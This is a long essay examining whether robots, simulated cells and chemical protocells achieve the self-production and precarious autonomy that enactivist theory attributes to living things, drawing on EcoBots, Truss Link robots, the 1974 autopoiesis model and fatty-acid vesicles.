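How well empowerment works depends on how far ahead the robot looks. If it considers only its next step, its empowerment is the same with a full battery as with ten steps of charge left, provided that it can still move normally. The designer chooses how far ahead the robot looks and which actions and sensors to include. Someone must also decide that having options is good, even though empowerment doesn't require specifying a particular state as good.

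### The designer's set point

Researchers who build homeostatic agents disagree about whether the agents' motives are their own. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) treats homeostasis as an intrinsic motivation of all living creatures. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, call it a general *extrinsic* motivation. The second description seems more accurate for simulated agents, because whoever chose 1.0 as the set point for energy could as easily have chosen 0.3.

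Man and Damasio have a better answer for a robot with a real body. A designer can choose the material of its skin but cannot decide how much strain will tear it. That limit is a fact about the robot, unlike the relay setting in Ashby's homeostat or the rule that a robot must stay on the left half of a table. The robot would also have to learn which objects and movements endanger its skin, so it could discover many of its particular goals, as Man and Damasio hope. But it would still learn to avoid tearing because of the reward, and if the reward's sign were reversed, the same robot would learn to look for sharp edges.

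Animals do not choose their set points either. Natural selection gave people a normal temperature of about 37°C, yet we still regard keeping warm as their own goal. So a norm can come from elsewhere and still belong to the system that follows it. For enactivists, the important difference is what happens to the regulator when regulation fails. The brain cells that help control a person's temperature die if that temperature goes far enough from normal, whereas a robot's processor usually keeps working when its skin tears.

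Sims's account helps to explain why a single set point cannot do what a living body does. He uses "self-concern" to mean a system's tendency, when disturbed, to bring about states that allow it to keep maintaining itself. The term does not imply awareness and can apply to a single cell. Besides the double use of bodily sensors, he identifies two necessary features in organisms. First, an organism takes in and exchanges energy by its own activity, and uses it to defend its boundary and produce its parts. Second, its parts are nested systems that support one another on different timescales and to some degree share a common fate.

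A muscle cell regulates its own chemistry while helping the animal find food, and it dies if the animal starves. A robot's arm motor doesn't regulate itself or need the battery to survive, and an engineer can move it to another robot when the first one fails. A designer who adds an energy set point gives the whole machine a target, but the survival of its parts still doesn't depend on whether the machine meets it.

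Sims acknowledges that artificial agents pose a difficulty because they don't ordinarily age or die. He replies that a machine may need processes that work like those of organisms without being biological. If so, a soft body is a useful start, since it has real limits and can be damaged by degrees. It would have to be connected to its controller much more closely than in any of the systems above, so that failing to maintain the skin, for example, would deprive the processor of what it needs to run in a way that recharging could not undo.

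Damasio has since stressed that existing AI is far from this. In *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, Cooperman quotes his view that artificial minds have no lives to worry about. Damasio does not rule out a machine developing some sense of itself, but he thinks it would not be a consciousness like ours.

### Building something that could suffer

If Man and Damasio's proposal worked as they hope, it might produce a machine that could suffer. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He starts from the principle that all sentient beings, and only sentient beings, are owed moral concern. He fears that negative experience could multiply rapidly in future machines. Software is easy to copy, so one mistake could create a great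 many systems that suffer, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a system does. He wants researchers to refine the ban gradually as evidence improves.

Today's homeostatic agents probably fall outside what Metzinger wants to stop, because a negative number in a reward function is little reason to suspect pain. A feeling machine built to study consciousness would be much closer to what he has in mind. Enactivists have a particular reason to take his argument seriously. They can dismiss worries about today's robots by arguing that nothing matters to a system that doesn't have to maintain itself, but by the same reasoning, the worry grows as they get closer to building one that does.

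*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. Another way to answer Metzinger would be to build a machine that had the benefits of pain without the suffering. Pain teaches an animal to protect an injury and to avoid whatever caused it, and a signal that the robot doesn't feel might teach it the same things. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) doubts that the function and the suffering can be separated. Man and Damasio can hardly rely on such a separation, since they want machines to care about what they do.

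Man and colleagues respond to worries about self-interested machines by proposing to give the machines more feelings. They wrote in 2022 that a robot with feelings of self-interest could come to understand the same feelings in others, and so have empathy. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* tests a simple version of this idea with pairs of simulated agents, in a task based on experiments on altruism in monkeys. Each agent had to regulate its own internal state. Agents did not learn to help when they could only observe a partner's state, but they did help when the experimenters linked the two states so that a partner's distress worsened an agent's own condition.

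Vulnerability alone was therefore not enough to produce concern for others, and the designer added the link that did. The reply is also more about the safety of people around the machine than about the machine's own welfare. If such agents could ever feel distress, the link would give each of them a second source of it.

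## Can a robot feed, repair and rebuild itself?

The homeostatic agents ate simulated food, so nobody had to work out how a body turns food into movement. A living cell has to extract energy from what it takes in, repair its membrane and replace parts as they wear out. Engineers have attempted all three jobs in hardware, but no single robot does them all.

### Running on dead flies

A group of roboticists in Bristol began with Slugbot, part of a plan for robots that would collect slugs and bring them to a shared digester. It failed, and according to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, the group might have dropped the idea if one member had not read a paper about microbial fuel cells.

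A microbial fuel cell has two sides, separated by a membrane that lets hydrogen ions through. On one side, bacteria break down food without oxygen. This releases electrons, and some of the bacteria pass them to an electrode, either directly or through chemicals such as sulphide. The electrons flow through a wire to a second electrode, which is open to the air, and the current can charge a capacitor on the way. The hydrogen ions cross the membrane and combine with the electrons and oxygen at the second electrode to form water.

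The group's robot EcoBot-II carried eight of these cells, each containing bacteria from sewage sludge and one dead fly. Each cell produced about 20 microwatts on average, so the eight together produced about 160 microwatts, too little to run a motor continuously. The robot therefore waited while its capacitors charged, then used the energy to drive about 2 centimetres toward a lamp, measure the temperature and send the reading by radio.

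Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006) report in *Energetically autonomous robots* that EcoBot-II repeated this cycle about every 14 minutes for 12 days. But their figures for the long runs, 150 moves in 264 hours, imply only one move about every hour and three-quarters. The robot covered about 2 metres in all. It used 9.5 of the roughly 700 joules in the eight flies.

Earlier robots of this kind ran on sugar and needed chemicals that they could not replace from their surroundings. EcoBot-II needed neither, but people still had to put in the flies, moisten the electrodes with artificial seawater and top up the cells with rainwater. The robot could not catch food or get rid of its waste.

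EcoBot-III could do more of this for itself. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) reports that the robot collected food and water, digested the food and expelled what was left. It ran on sludge for seven days, until it had a mechanical failure that people had to fix. A review, *Microbial fuel cells*, calls it the first self-sustainable robot to complete the cycle from eating to excretion. It did so in a controlled setting, feeding from a dispenser designed for it.

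A robot that feeds itself in open water must get more energy from each meal than it spends obtaining the next. *Row-bot* (Philamore, Rossiter and colleagues, 2015) describes a swimming robot that came close, modelled on the water boatman, an insect that rows with its legs. The robot's single fuel cell produced more energy than it took to make the movements that refuel the cell. However, the team demonstrated the energy production and the movement separately, so the robot never ran on energy from its own meals.

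A later robot, with a soft mouth that opens to let in dirty water, shows the difficulty more clearly. In *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots*, Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2016) calculated that opening and closing the mouth took only 0.2 joules of mechanical work, but the motor they first measured used 5.6 joules to do it. They harvested an average of 2.64 joules from the fuel cell. The motors and controller that actually opened the mouth and pulled the robot through its tank used 345 joules, about 130 times as much. They could feed the robot this way 25 times over almost a year only because the energy for feeding came from another source. They then chose more efficient motors and tested them on a copy of the robot that contained no microbes.

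Newer fuel cells produce more power. Binghamton University reports an aquatic robot whose bacteria generate close to 1 milliwatt. The bacteria turn into spores when the water is too cold or lacks nutrients, and become active again when conditions improve. *Intestine-inspired bacterial biobattery creates 8 times the power* (Uko, 2026) describes a battery from the same university with a surface like the finger-shaped villi of the small intestine, which gives it far more power than a flat design. Improvements like these could eventually let a foraging robot gather as much energy as it uses.

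### The robot and its microbes

Melhuish and colleagues describe EcoBot-II as a symbiosis in which the robot houses and feeds the microbes that supply its electricity. They also call such robots autonomous, using an adapted definition. The biologist Stuart Kauffman defined an autonomous agent as a self-reproducing system that can carry out a cycle of thermodynamic work, and they dropped the requirement that it reproduce itself.

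Froese and Ziemke agree that this is a symbiosis but use a stricter idea of autonomy. The bacteria produce themselves, but carrying them doesn't make the robot's plastic frame produce itself. On their analysis, only the loop of foraging and energy production could be autonomous, not the robot itself.

EcoBot-II did not have such a loop. It drove toward a lamp, which brought it no food, and its bacteria would have kept digesting flies even if someone had removed its wheels. EcoBot-III came closer, since its collecting kept the bacteria alive and their current powered the collecting. But a person could have kept the bacteria alive by feeding them by hand, or kept the collecting going by connecting a battery to the motors, so either half of the loop could have continued without the other. By Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, the loop was therefore no more precarious than that of a robot that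 drives to a dock to recharge.

The two robots still differ in that one with a flat battery only needs recharging, whereas EcoBot-III's bacteria could starve to death if it stopped feeding. The dead bacteria would be easy to replace with more sludge from a sewage works. Bacteria that form spores make the robot more useful because they reduce this loss.

Some symbioses have become single organisms. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They can no longer live alone because most of the genes for their proteins are now in the cell's nucleus. The cell makes most of a mitochondrion's parts, and the mitochondrion supplies energy for making them. EcoBot's bacteria, by contrast, could return to the sewage works, and they do not replace the robot's worn parts, such as its wheels.

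### Closing a cut

A cut in ordinary rubber is permanent because the chemical bonds that held its long molecules together do not form again. Self-healing polymers contain bonds that can break and re-form. If the two faces of a cut touch, molecules from each side can work their way into the other and bond there. Some of these materials heal at room temperature, while others need heat, which loosens the bonds so that the molecules can move. The bonds then re-form as the material cools. A gaping cut will not heal unless something presses the faces together.

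Heaters and clamps add weight and use energy, which matters most for a robot that has to carry its own power supply. *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics*, a review, therefore recommends materials that heal without a trigger or in response to sunlight, water or air. This is good practical advice, but it makes healing less like something the robot does. A skin that closes by itself at room temperature will close just as well when the robot is switched off, so by Di Paolo and Thompson's test the repair does not depend on the robot's activity.

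*How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (Dam, 2026) describes a metal tendon for legged robots. One section of the tendon is made of an alloy of bismuth, lead, tin, cadmium and indium that melts at 47°C. If this section breaks, melting the alloy can rejoin the pieces. In earlier versions the join was weak because an oxide film formed on the broken surfaces. In the new version, the robot moves so that the molten metal sloshes about and breaks up the film.

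In bench tests, the healed section of the tendon held loads of tens of kilograms. A one-legged robot broke its tendon when it landed from a jump or drop, healed it, and then squatted 13 times without breaking it again. The squats show that the repair can bear a load, but not how long it will last in a working robot.

Here the robot's movement helps repair the tendon, and the repair lets the robot keep moving. This is a small loop of the kind enactivists look for. But unlike a cell's membrane, which needs constant repair, an unbroken tendon would still be sound after a year on a shelf. The tendon also heals with the alloy it already has, and the robot could not make more if some leaked out.

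### Robots that take in other robots

A robot that loses material needs new parts. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues propose that robots should get these parts from their surroundings and from one another. They count a process as robot metabolism if the robot grows without active physical help from anything except robots made of the same components, and if it receives nothing from outside except energy and more of those components.

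The robots are built from Truss Links, bars that can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres. Each end holds a magnetic ball that turns freely, so two links can snap together at almost any angle when they come close enough. A single link can only crawl forward and backward, but three links joined in a triangle can steer.

In the main demonstration, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. These joined into a flat diamond with a tail, which crawled off a ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill.

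Columbia Engineering's announcement, *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, describes machines that can "grow," "heal" and improve themselves. In every physical experiment, however, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, either commanding them individually or starting a programmed sequence of movements. The two conditions allow this because they rule out physical help but not decisions made by someone else.

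The team also arranged the surroundings. During 37 attempts at the tetrahedron, they moved and tilted the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned the controls. They first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In another experiment, a finished tetrahedron on a platform reached down through a slot and lifted a flat group of links so they could close into a second tetrahedron. With the final set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts.

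Wyder and colleagues tested how much the operator mattered by giving simulated links random commands. In 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, the diamond with a tail formed in 44.3 per cent, helped by starting positions that favoured it. The tetrahedron never formed. They argue that it would have formed with enough time, since the operator had shown it was possible, and that links could therefore "grow" by acting at random. That may be true in principle, but zero successes in 2,000 runs suggests a chance below about 0.15 per cent per run, possibly far below.

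The links can also replace one another. When a link's battery runs low, the link contracts fully, pulling its magnets inside so that it lets go. Wyder and colleagues compare this to programmed cell death in animals. In their demonstration, a tetrahedron attached itself to a fresh link and dropped a "dead" one, which rolled away down the slope. The tetrahedron then toppled over twice to reach the right position and took up the fresh link as its walking stick.

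The dead link had run out of charge but was not broken. Its neighbours could not recharge it because the magnetic connectors carry no power. The robot could get more energy only by adding links whose batteries people had charged.

### Making parts and finding them

The table compares three of these machines with a cell.

| | What it makes | What it takes in | If its activity stops |
|---|---|---|---|
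| EcoBot-III | Electricity, through bacteria that also make more bacteria | Food and water | The bacteria starve, but the hardware lasts |
| Robot with a healing tendon | A new join in the same metal | Energy | The tendon stays as it is |
| Truss Link robot | Connections between finished links | Charged links | The links separate when their batteries run low, but stay intact |
| Cell | Its proteins, its membrane and the machinery that makes them | Nutrients | It breaks down |

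A Truss Link robot that found no fresh links would eventually come apart, but only because a program makes each link detach, so it is not really precarious. If a programmer deleted that instruction, the robot would stay in one piece with flat batteries, because its magnets hold without power. Even the separated links would work again after a recharge.

Living tissue also depends less on having the right parts in the right places than Truss Links do. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) lists growth by the self-assembly of active components among five principles that engineers could borrow from biology. One example is a newt's kidney tubule, which in cross-section normally has eight to ten cells around a central channel. In newts with extra copies of their genome, the cells are larger and fewer of them form the same tubule. When the cells are enormous,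 a single one bends around to enclose the channel. Truss Links are active in that they have motors, but a central server controls them, and the programs that move a whole structure work only if each numbered link is in its expected place.

Wyder and colleagues liken their small set of standard parts to the 20 amino acids from which organisms build proteins. The comparison is fair up to a point, since organisms don't make everything from scratch either. People, for example, have to get nine of the amino acids from food. But a cell assembles amino acids into thousands of different proteins, including many of the proteins that carry out this assembly. The robot gets its Truss Links ready-made from the team, which built each one from bought motors, a microcontroller, batteries and a 3D-printed shell. The materials for each link cost more than $200.

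Sims distinguishes in the same way between a robot that builds copies of itself from supplied materials and a system that continually synthesises its own parts. He thinks the first could be a starting point for the second, which no self-replicating robot has yet achieved. He notes that metabolism takes place at the scale of nanometres, where molecules are always moving and a cell only has to bias where they go. Engineers can already make things that small, so he does not think scale alone rules out an artificial metabolism. Wyder and colleagues hope to shrink their links until one robot can contain millions of them, but someone would still have to manufacture the links.

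## Can a simulated cell produce itself?

Unlike a Truss Link robot, a simulated cell may be able to build its own parts, because a programmer can write rules that let its particles make one another. Maturana and Varela tried this with Ricardo Uribe soon after defining autopoiesis. In their program, described in *Autopoiesis* (1974), a membrane forms around a catalyst and replaces its own pieces as they decay.

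### A membrane on a grid

The program runs on a rectangular grid, where each position is empty or holds one particle. Most particles are substrate (*S*), the raw material. One or a few are catalysts (*K*), which turn substrate into links (*L*). There are no links at the start.

| Reaction | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Production | *K* + 2*S* → *K* + *L* | Two substrate particles next to a catalyst become one link |
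| Bonding | *L* + *L* + … | Neighbouring links join into a chain, with at most two bonds each |
| Decay | *L* → 2*S* | A link turns back into substrate, whether or not it has bonded |

Everything except bonded links moves at random. Free links push substrate out of their way, and the catalyst, which is heavier, pushes both. Neither the catalyst nor free links can pass through a chain of bonded links, but substrate can if the chain is only one link thick. A closed chain therefore works like a cell's membrane, letting raw material in and keeping the catalyst and any new links inside.

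Battle's *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium* follows one run of the program. The catalyst makes a link at the first step, and by the third step some links have begun to bond. At the eighth step, two adjacent links at the top cannot bond because the rules forbid sharp bends. By the sixteenth step, the obstructing link has decayed, which helps the remaining links bond into a closed ring that forms the membrane around the catalyst.

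The membrane's links also keep decaying, and each decay opens a gap. Meanwhile, the catalyst has kept making links, which drift around inside because they cannot get out. If one drifts into the gap, it bonds with the loose ends and closes the ring again. If the catalyst drifts out first, no new links form inside, and the old membrane eventually falls apart.

Varela, Maturana and Uribe found that a lasting membrane formed only if each link's chance of decaying was below about 0.01 per step. At that rate, a ring of ten links, roughly the smallest that can enclose anything, loses a link about every ten steps, and a ring of twenty loses one about every five. The catalyst can make at most one link per step, and each new link must drift into the gap by chance before it decays. Larger rings therefore break more often than a single catalyst can mend them, which limits the size of the cell.

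If someone stopped the program while the catalyst was inside a closed ring, every particle would still be in the right place. Varela, Maturana and Uribe say that the result would be a crystal rather than a self-producing cell, because a cell produces itself by continually replacing its parts.

### The rule that the paper left out

Anyone who programmed the printed rules exactly would have had trouble getting this result. McMullin (1997) compared the published algorithm with the published runs and found several significant discrepancies. When McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt the program, they learned that the result depended on an interaction the 1974 paper had not mentioned, which they found only in unpublished source code for an early version of the model.

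The missing interaction, called "chain-based bond inhibition", stops free links from bonding with one another when they are close to an existing chain. Under the printed rules, a link bonds as soon as it can after it forms or moves. Two new links that met inside the membrane would bond, and bonded links cannot move. The interior would fill with short, fixed chains, and there might be no free link to fill a gap in the membrane. In a small cell, almost every interior position is close to the membrane, so the inhibition keeps new links free until a gap opens.

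The 1974 paper says its particles must be able to do four things: react selectively, link up, move and decay. All four may well be indispensable, as the paper claims, but particles that had these properties and followed the printed rules still lacked something the cell needed to repair itself.

### Does the catalyst need the membrane?

No reaction in the program makes the catalyst, and the catalyst never decays. Varela, Maturana and Uribe allow for this in a six-step test for self-production. The system's own reactions must produce the parts of the boundary, but another part may be supplied ready-made if it is permanent and needed to produce the rest.

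The exemption is debatable, and a further difficulty is that the catalyst can work well without a membrane. Battle rebuilt the chemistry with particles that move and collide in continuous space instead of on a grid. Starting with 500 substrate particles, he ran it for 30 minutes with bonding and again without. It produced an average of 12.46 links when a membrane could form and 17.56 when it could not, because the membrane gets in the way of the substrate.

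Battle takes this difference as a sign of artificial life because the membrane shifts the system away from the balance its chemistry would otherwise reach. But the result counts against operational closure. In Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure, the membrane enables production only if production stops without the membrane, but here it increases. The membrane keeps new links close to where gaps will open, so containment and repair depend on each other. Production supports both without depending on either, much as the sun supports a plant.

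### A cell with no permanent parts

The model cell that Bourgine and Stewart published in 2004 avoids both problems. As Froese and Ziemke describe it, a spherical membrane made of C particles encloses a small volume. The raw material, A, passes freely through the membrane. On the inner surface, the C particles help pairs of A particles combine into B. B cannot pass through an intact membrane, so it accumulates inside up to a limit. Each C particle eventually decays into D, which drifts away and leaves a hole. If a B particle hits the hole, it sticks there and becomes a new C, but if the hole is too big, the B may escape instead.

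Here the membrane is the catalyst. B cannot form without C, and B is needed to replace the C that decays. Every part the cell needs to keep going comes either from outside as raw material or from the cell's own reactions.

A simple tally shows when repair can keep up with decay. Suppose that C particles decay at a rate *k*, so that each lasts for an average time of 1/*k*. Suppose also that each one produces *q* particles of B per unit of time, and that a fraction *s* of these would reach a hole and fill it when holes are available. The membrane can last only if

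*qs*/*k* ≥ 1

In other words, each C must give rise to at least one replacement before it decays. This condition does not depend on the membrane's size, because a membrane with twice as many C particles loses twice as many and makes twice as much B. The 1974 cell lacks this advantage because its one catalyst has to supply the whole ring.

If a C lasts 100 seconds and produces a B every 40 seconds, it makes 2.5 of them in its lifetime. The cell can then lose up to 60 per cent of its B and still replace each C. If larger holes let 70 per cent escape, each C leaves only 0.75 replacements, so the membrane shrinks, the holes grow, and more B escapes. A shortage of raw material can also kill the cell. Two A particles have to meet to make a B, so under the usual law for reaction rates, halving the concentration of A cuts production to a quarter. Each C would then make about 0.6 of a replacement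 even if nothing leaked.

These limits follow from how the cell's reactions depend on one another, so nobody has to program them in explicitly. Ashby, by contrast, chose where the homeostat's relays would close. But a simulated cell near its limits, barely replacing its membrane, follows the same reactions as one with plenty of B to spare, so it has a viability constraint without adaptivity.

*Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Bourgine, 2010) proposed a definition requiring a self-producing system to also regulate the boundary conditions it needs to continue. The model cell might meet this definition simply by keeping its B inside. Whether that counts as regulation depends on whether a regulator must be distinct from what it regulates.

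### Climbing a gradient by repairing a wall

Ikegami and Suzuki returned to the 1974 grid and added three rules that let the membrane change shape. A free link can insert itself into a neighbouring stretch of membrane. A link at a right-angled corner can drop out, and it then decays into two substrate particles. Bonded links can also shift into empty neighbouring positions, as long as their bonds do not break. Each of these changes happens at a fixed rate.

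With these rules, the whole cell begins to move. It wanders at random if the substrate is spread evenly. If one side has more substrate, the cell tends to move toward that side, although it has no sensor or motor.

Froese and Ziemke report that the cell's membrane breaks and mends more often at the rear, the side facing away from the richer substrate. The link that mends a break comes from inside the cell and joins the broken ends. Each repair can therefore move the rear wall slightly inward, and repeated repairs would move the cell toward the richer substrate.

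Round cells follow the gradient faster than rugged or spiky ones. A cell that loses links easily is rounder because the links it loses are at right-angled corners.

Froese and Ziemke compare the result with the swimming of *E. coli*, which also searches at random and then moves toward food. They regard the cell as a minimal model of a system with its own goals, because Ikegami and Suzuki changed the conditions in which it forms and did not program it to seek substrate. This is a fair account of how the behaviour arose, but calling substrate the cell's goal is a further claim. The cell moves up the gradient because of where its wall breaks. If the same chemistry had made the front wall break more often, the cell might have moved away from substrate just as naturally.

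### Swimming according to metabolism

Another group of models links movement to how well a system is maintaining itself. *A Factory that Makes Itself*, Beer's commentary on the 1974 paper, lists an early one from 2009 by Matthew Egbert and Di Paolo. The following year, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo simulated a very simple protocell (a hypothetical forerunner of the living cell) that swims like *E. coli*. It travels in a straight line for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction.

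In this model of bacterial swimming, the chance of tumbling depends on a substance that the cell's metabolism produces, whereas most models include a sensor that responds to food outside the cell. Cells tend to gather where their metabolism runs well, so they are attracted to substances they can use and repelled by substances that interfere with that use. If their metabolism changed so that they could use a new food, that food could attract them without a new sensor. A substance that only resembled food would not attract them.

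The protocell comes closer to sense-making than the moving cell does, because what attracts it depends on what keeps its metabolism going. It also improves on Di Paolo's light-seeking robot, whose neurons did not need light. But the protocell's metabolism does not build its means of swimming. The programmers supplied that and decided how metabolism would affect swimming, and they could as easily have reversed the effect.

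### Why regulation needs some independence

Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, explain what the moving cell lacks. They distinguish two ways a self-maintaining system can survive a disturbance. In the simplest systems, the processes that build the system also absorb the disturbance, and there is no separate regulator. An adaptive system has a further mechanism that detects how the system is doing and switches or adjusts the other processes. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that this mechanism can tell good tendencies from bad ones and act on the difference only if it can vary somewhat independently of the processes it monitors. They call this "decoupling".

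*E. coli* provides two examples. It normally lives on glucose, but when glucose runs low and lactose is plentiful, lactose helps switch on almost inactive genes for the enzymes that digest it. The cell doesn't need these genes to digest glucose, so they can stay idle until it needs lactose. The bacterium's swimming depends on a separate set of reactions, which compare the current concentration of an attractant with the concentration a moment earlier and change how the flagella rotate. The cell has to make the proteins that carry out these reactions, which play no part in building the cell.

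Barandiaran and Moreno's third example, the bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola*, lives inside insects, where conditions hardly vary, and has lost most of its capacity to adapt. A living thing can therefore survive with very little regulation, but only if something else keeps its surroundings stable. Froese and Ziemke compare Bourgine and Stewart's cell to this bacterium.

A regulator that is partly separate from the metabolism can also change without putting the whole metabolism at risk. But too much separation is dangerous too. For example, a bacterium whose sensors respond to a sugar's shape may swim toward an imitation that it cannot digest.

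The moving cell's membrane acts as its boundary, sensor and motor through the same breaks and repairs. The cell cannot move faster when it is short of substrate, or stay put when it has enough, unless its repair process also changes. Froese and Ziemke suggested letting the cell control how readily its links drop out, but on Barandiaran and Moreno's view, whatever set that rate would have to be distinct from the repair process. Egbert and colleagues' protocell has a swimming mechanism that can vary separately from its metabolism, but the protocell does not produce that mechanism itself.

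Barandiaran and Moreno doubt that such a regulator could arise and serve the metabolism properly without natural selection. Artificial evolution might therefore produce one in simulated cells that already produce themselves and reproduce. Programmers have extended the simulated chemistry from 1974 to cells that reproduce. For selection to build a regulator, those cells would also have to pass on useful variations, and their chemistry would have to allow parts that could serve as sensors or switches.

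Much of the later work has had other aims. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer observed that most models had only shown that self-production can occur, with little mathematical analysis of how the resulting systems behave. In a 2016 study, he and several colleagues examined which configurations of a simulated cell are viable when its metabolism and boundary build each other. In *Biological Organisation and Viability*, a thesis supervised by Beer, Gaul (2025) extends a theory first developed for small patterns in the Game of Life to a wider family of cellular automata and to a version with continuous space. The theory can be used to work out, from a pattern's organisation, which surroundings would destroy it. This is progress in showing how limits can arise without a designer choosing them, but a cell would still need a way to detect that it was approaching them.

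### What the programmer supplies

A separate objection is that these cells owe too much to their programmers, who supplied the particles, the reactions and, in 1974, the catalyst. But real cells did not make their own physics either. Varela, Maturana and Uribe also have a partial answer, because their rules govern individual particles and do not specify a cell. The same links can form an open chain, which does not produce itself. The programmer therefore sets up an environment in which the cell has to form, as Froese and Ziemke ask of enactive AI.

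The 1974 model relies on a catalyst that lasts forever, but Bourgine and Stewart showed how to do without a permanent one. The simulated physics is a more persistent problem because programmers can adjust it until a cell appears. The first cell needed both bond inhibition and a low rate of decay, and the moving cell needed three more rules. A programmer who keeps changing the rules this way may end up specifying the result.

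Another of Battle's models shows how easily this can happen. He divided the chemistry into an inside and an outside and tracked only the number of particles in each. The number of links settled at about 6.6, however much substrate he put outside at the start. He interpreted this stability as an internal goal. But in his equations, substrate enters at a rate of 1/(*L* + 1), where *L* is the number of links, and the amount outside does not affect this rate. Each link that decays takes two substrate particles out of the cell, and links decay at a rate of 0.01*L*, so the system is in balance when

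1/(*L* + 1) = 0.02*L*

The solution is about 6.6. The cell is insensitive to the amount of substrate outside because of the membrane formula, which Battle wrote himself.

The programs also leave out the energy needed to stay alive. In the 1974 model, links form and fall apart in an endless cycle. A real catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions and cannot keep such a cycle going without a supply of energy. Barandiaran and Moreno criticise Maturana and Varela's theory for setting energy aside in the same way. The 1974 cell cannot run out of energy because the model doesn't include any, and it cannot run out of raw material because decayed links turn back into substrate.

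## Do chemical protocells and machines made of living cells come closer?

When a simulated cell dies, its membrane breaks up and its contents scatter, but the computer runs as it did before, and anyone with a saved copy can restore the cell. This seems to support Di Paolo and Thompson's view that a model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous. The argument needs some care, though, because a bacterium's atoms also survive its death.

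### Simulation or instance

Christopher Langton, who helped to found artificial life in the late 1980s, thought that being alive depends on how a thing is organised, not on what it is made of. If he was right, a cell in a program could be as alive as a cell in a pond. A dying bacterium loses its organisation while its atoms last, and the same is true of a dying simulated cell. The parts of a simulated cell also have real effects on one another. In the 1974 program, the memory locations that represent the membrane stop the processor from moving the catalyst past them.

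A better objection concerns decay. A real membrane deteriorates by itself, and repairing it takes work. In the program, links decay or form only because the processor carries out instructions, using power that the simulated cell does nothing to obtain. The simulated processes may be closed, but they are precarious only because of the decay rule. If a programmer deleted that rule, the membrane would last as long as the computer's memory did. Margaret Boden came to a similar conclusion in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999). She argued that metabolism involves using real energy to build and maintain a body, so purely virtual creatures do not metabolize.

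Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines*, contrast the idea that living systems carry out computations with the idea that computation only describes them. For example, an algorithm can describe what the Watt governor, a mechanical regulator for steam engines, does, but the governor does not run the algorithm, and one that did would work far worse. Similarly, a program might capture every regularity in a cell without being a cell. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports a simulation of a minimal bacterium's whole life cycle, including its metabolism, DNA replication and division, but few people would conclude that the computer contained a bacterium.

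Models can still serve as proofs of concept. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues describe artificial life as a collection of thought experiments animated by models, and running one can expose a mistake that nobody noticed on paper. McMullin and Varela discovered that the 1974 rules were incomplete when they tried to rebuild the program. On this view, a simulated cell shows that a boundary and the production of its parts can sustain each other under certain rules. Chemists then have to find molecules that behave the same way.

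### Vesicles that make their own membrane

The chemist Pier Luigi Luisi and his group looked for such molecules among fatty acids. In water, oleate, a form of the main fatty acid in olive oil, can assemble into vesicles, which are tiny bubbles enclosed by a membrane. In 1994 the group added oleic anhydride, two oleic acid units joined into one molecule, to these vesicles. It does not dissolve in water, but it binds to the membranes and splits there into more oleate, so the membranes grow and the vesicles multiply.

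These vesicles had no process that broke their membranes down. In 2001 Zepik, Blöchliger and Luisi added one, using osmium tetroxide to turn oleate into a compound that does not form vesicles. If *M* is the amount of membrane, and both reactions run in proportion to it, then roughly

d*M*/d*t* = (*a* − *b*)*M*

where *a* is the rate of production and *b* the rate of destruction. The membrane grows when *a* is larger and disappears when *b* is larger. When the two are equal, the amount stays constant, and the group called this homeostasis. All three outcomes occurred in the experiments.

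In the simplified equation, however, the balanced state does not correct itself. If the vesicles lost a tenth of their membrane, they would stay a tenth smaller, and if *a* fell slightly below *b*, they would slowly vanish. The chemists supplied all the ingredients and produced the balance by adjusting their concentrations. Luisi has also acknowledged that the vesicles have no internal metabolism, because everything happens at the membrane.

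The oxidant does the same job in the flask as the decay rule in the 1974 program, so using real chemicals does not by itself make a system precarious. *Coupled Metabolic Cycles Allow Out‐of‐Equilibrium Autopoietic Vesicle Replication* (Engwerda, Southworth and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty with self-replicating vesicles that ran on chemical fuel. The vesicles were too stable for the reaction meant to break them down, and the team had to add a catalyst before production and breakdown formed a cycle.

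Other chemists choose building blocks that fall apart without such help. *DNA affects the phenotype of fuel-dependent coacervate droplets* describes droplets whose building blocks hold together only after a chemical fuel activates them, and water then deactivates them. The droplets grow when fuel is plentiful and dissolve when it runs out, so they exist only as long as the reaction continues. But the reaction does not obviously need the droplets. If the fuel would activate the building blocks just as well without the droplets, the dependence is one-way and the system is not closed.

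### Droplets that swim

A cell that stays in one place may use up its food and foul its surroundings. Hanczyc, Toyota and colleagues therefore proposed in 2007 that artificial cells would need to move. They placed oil droplets containing oleic anhydride in alkaline water that contained oleate. The anhydride reacts with water at a droplet's surface and makes the water there more acidic. Small random differences leave one side more acidic than the other, and the droplet starts to move. The oil inside circulates and carries fresh anhydride to the surface, which keeps the reaction and the movement going.

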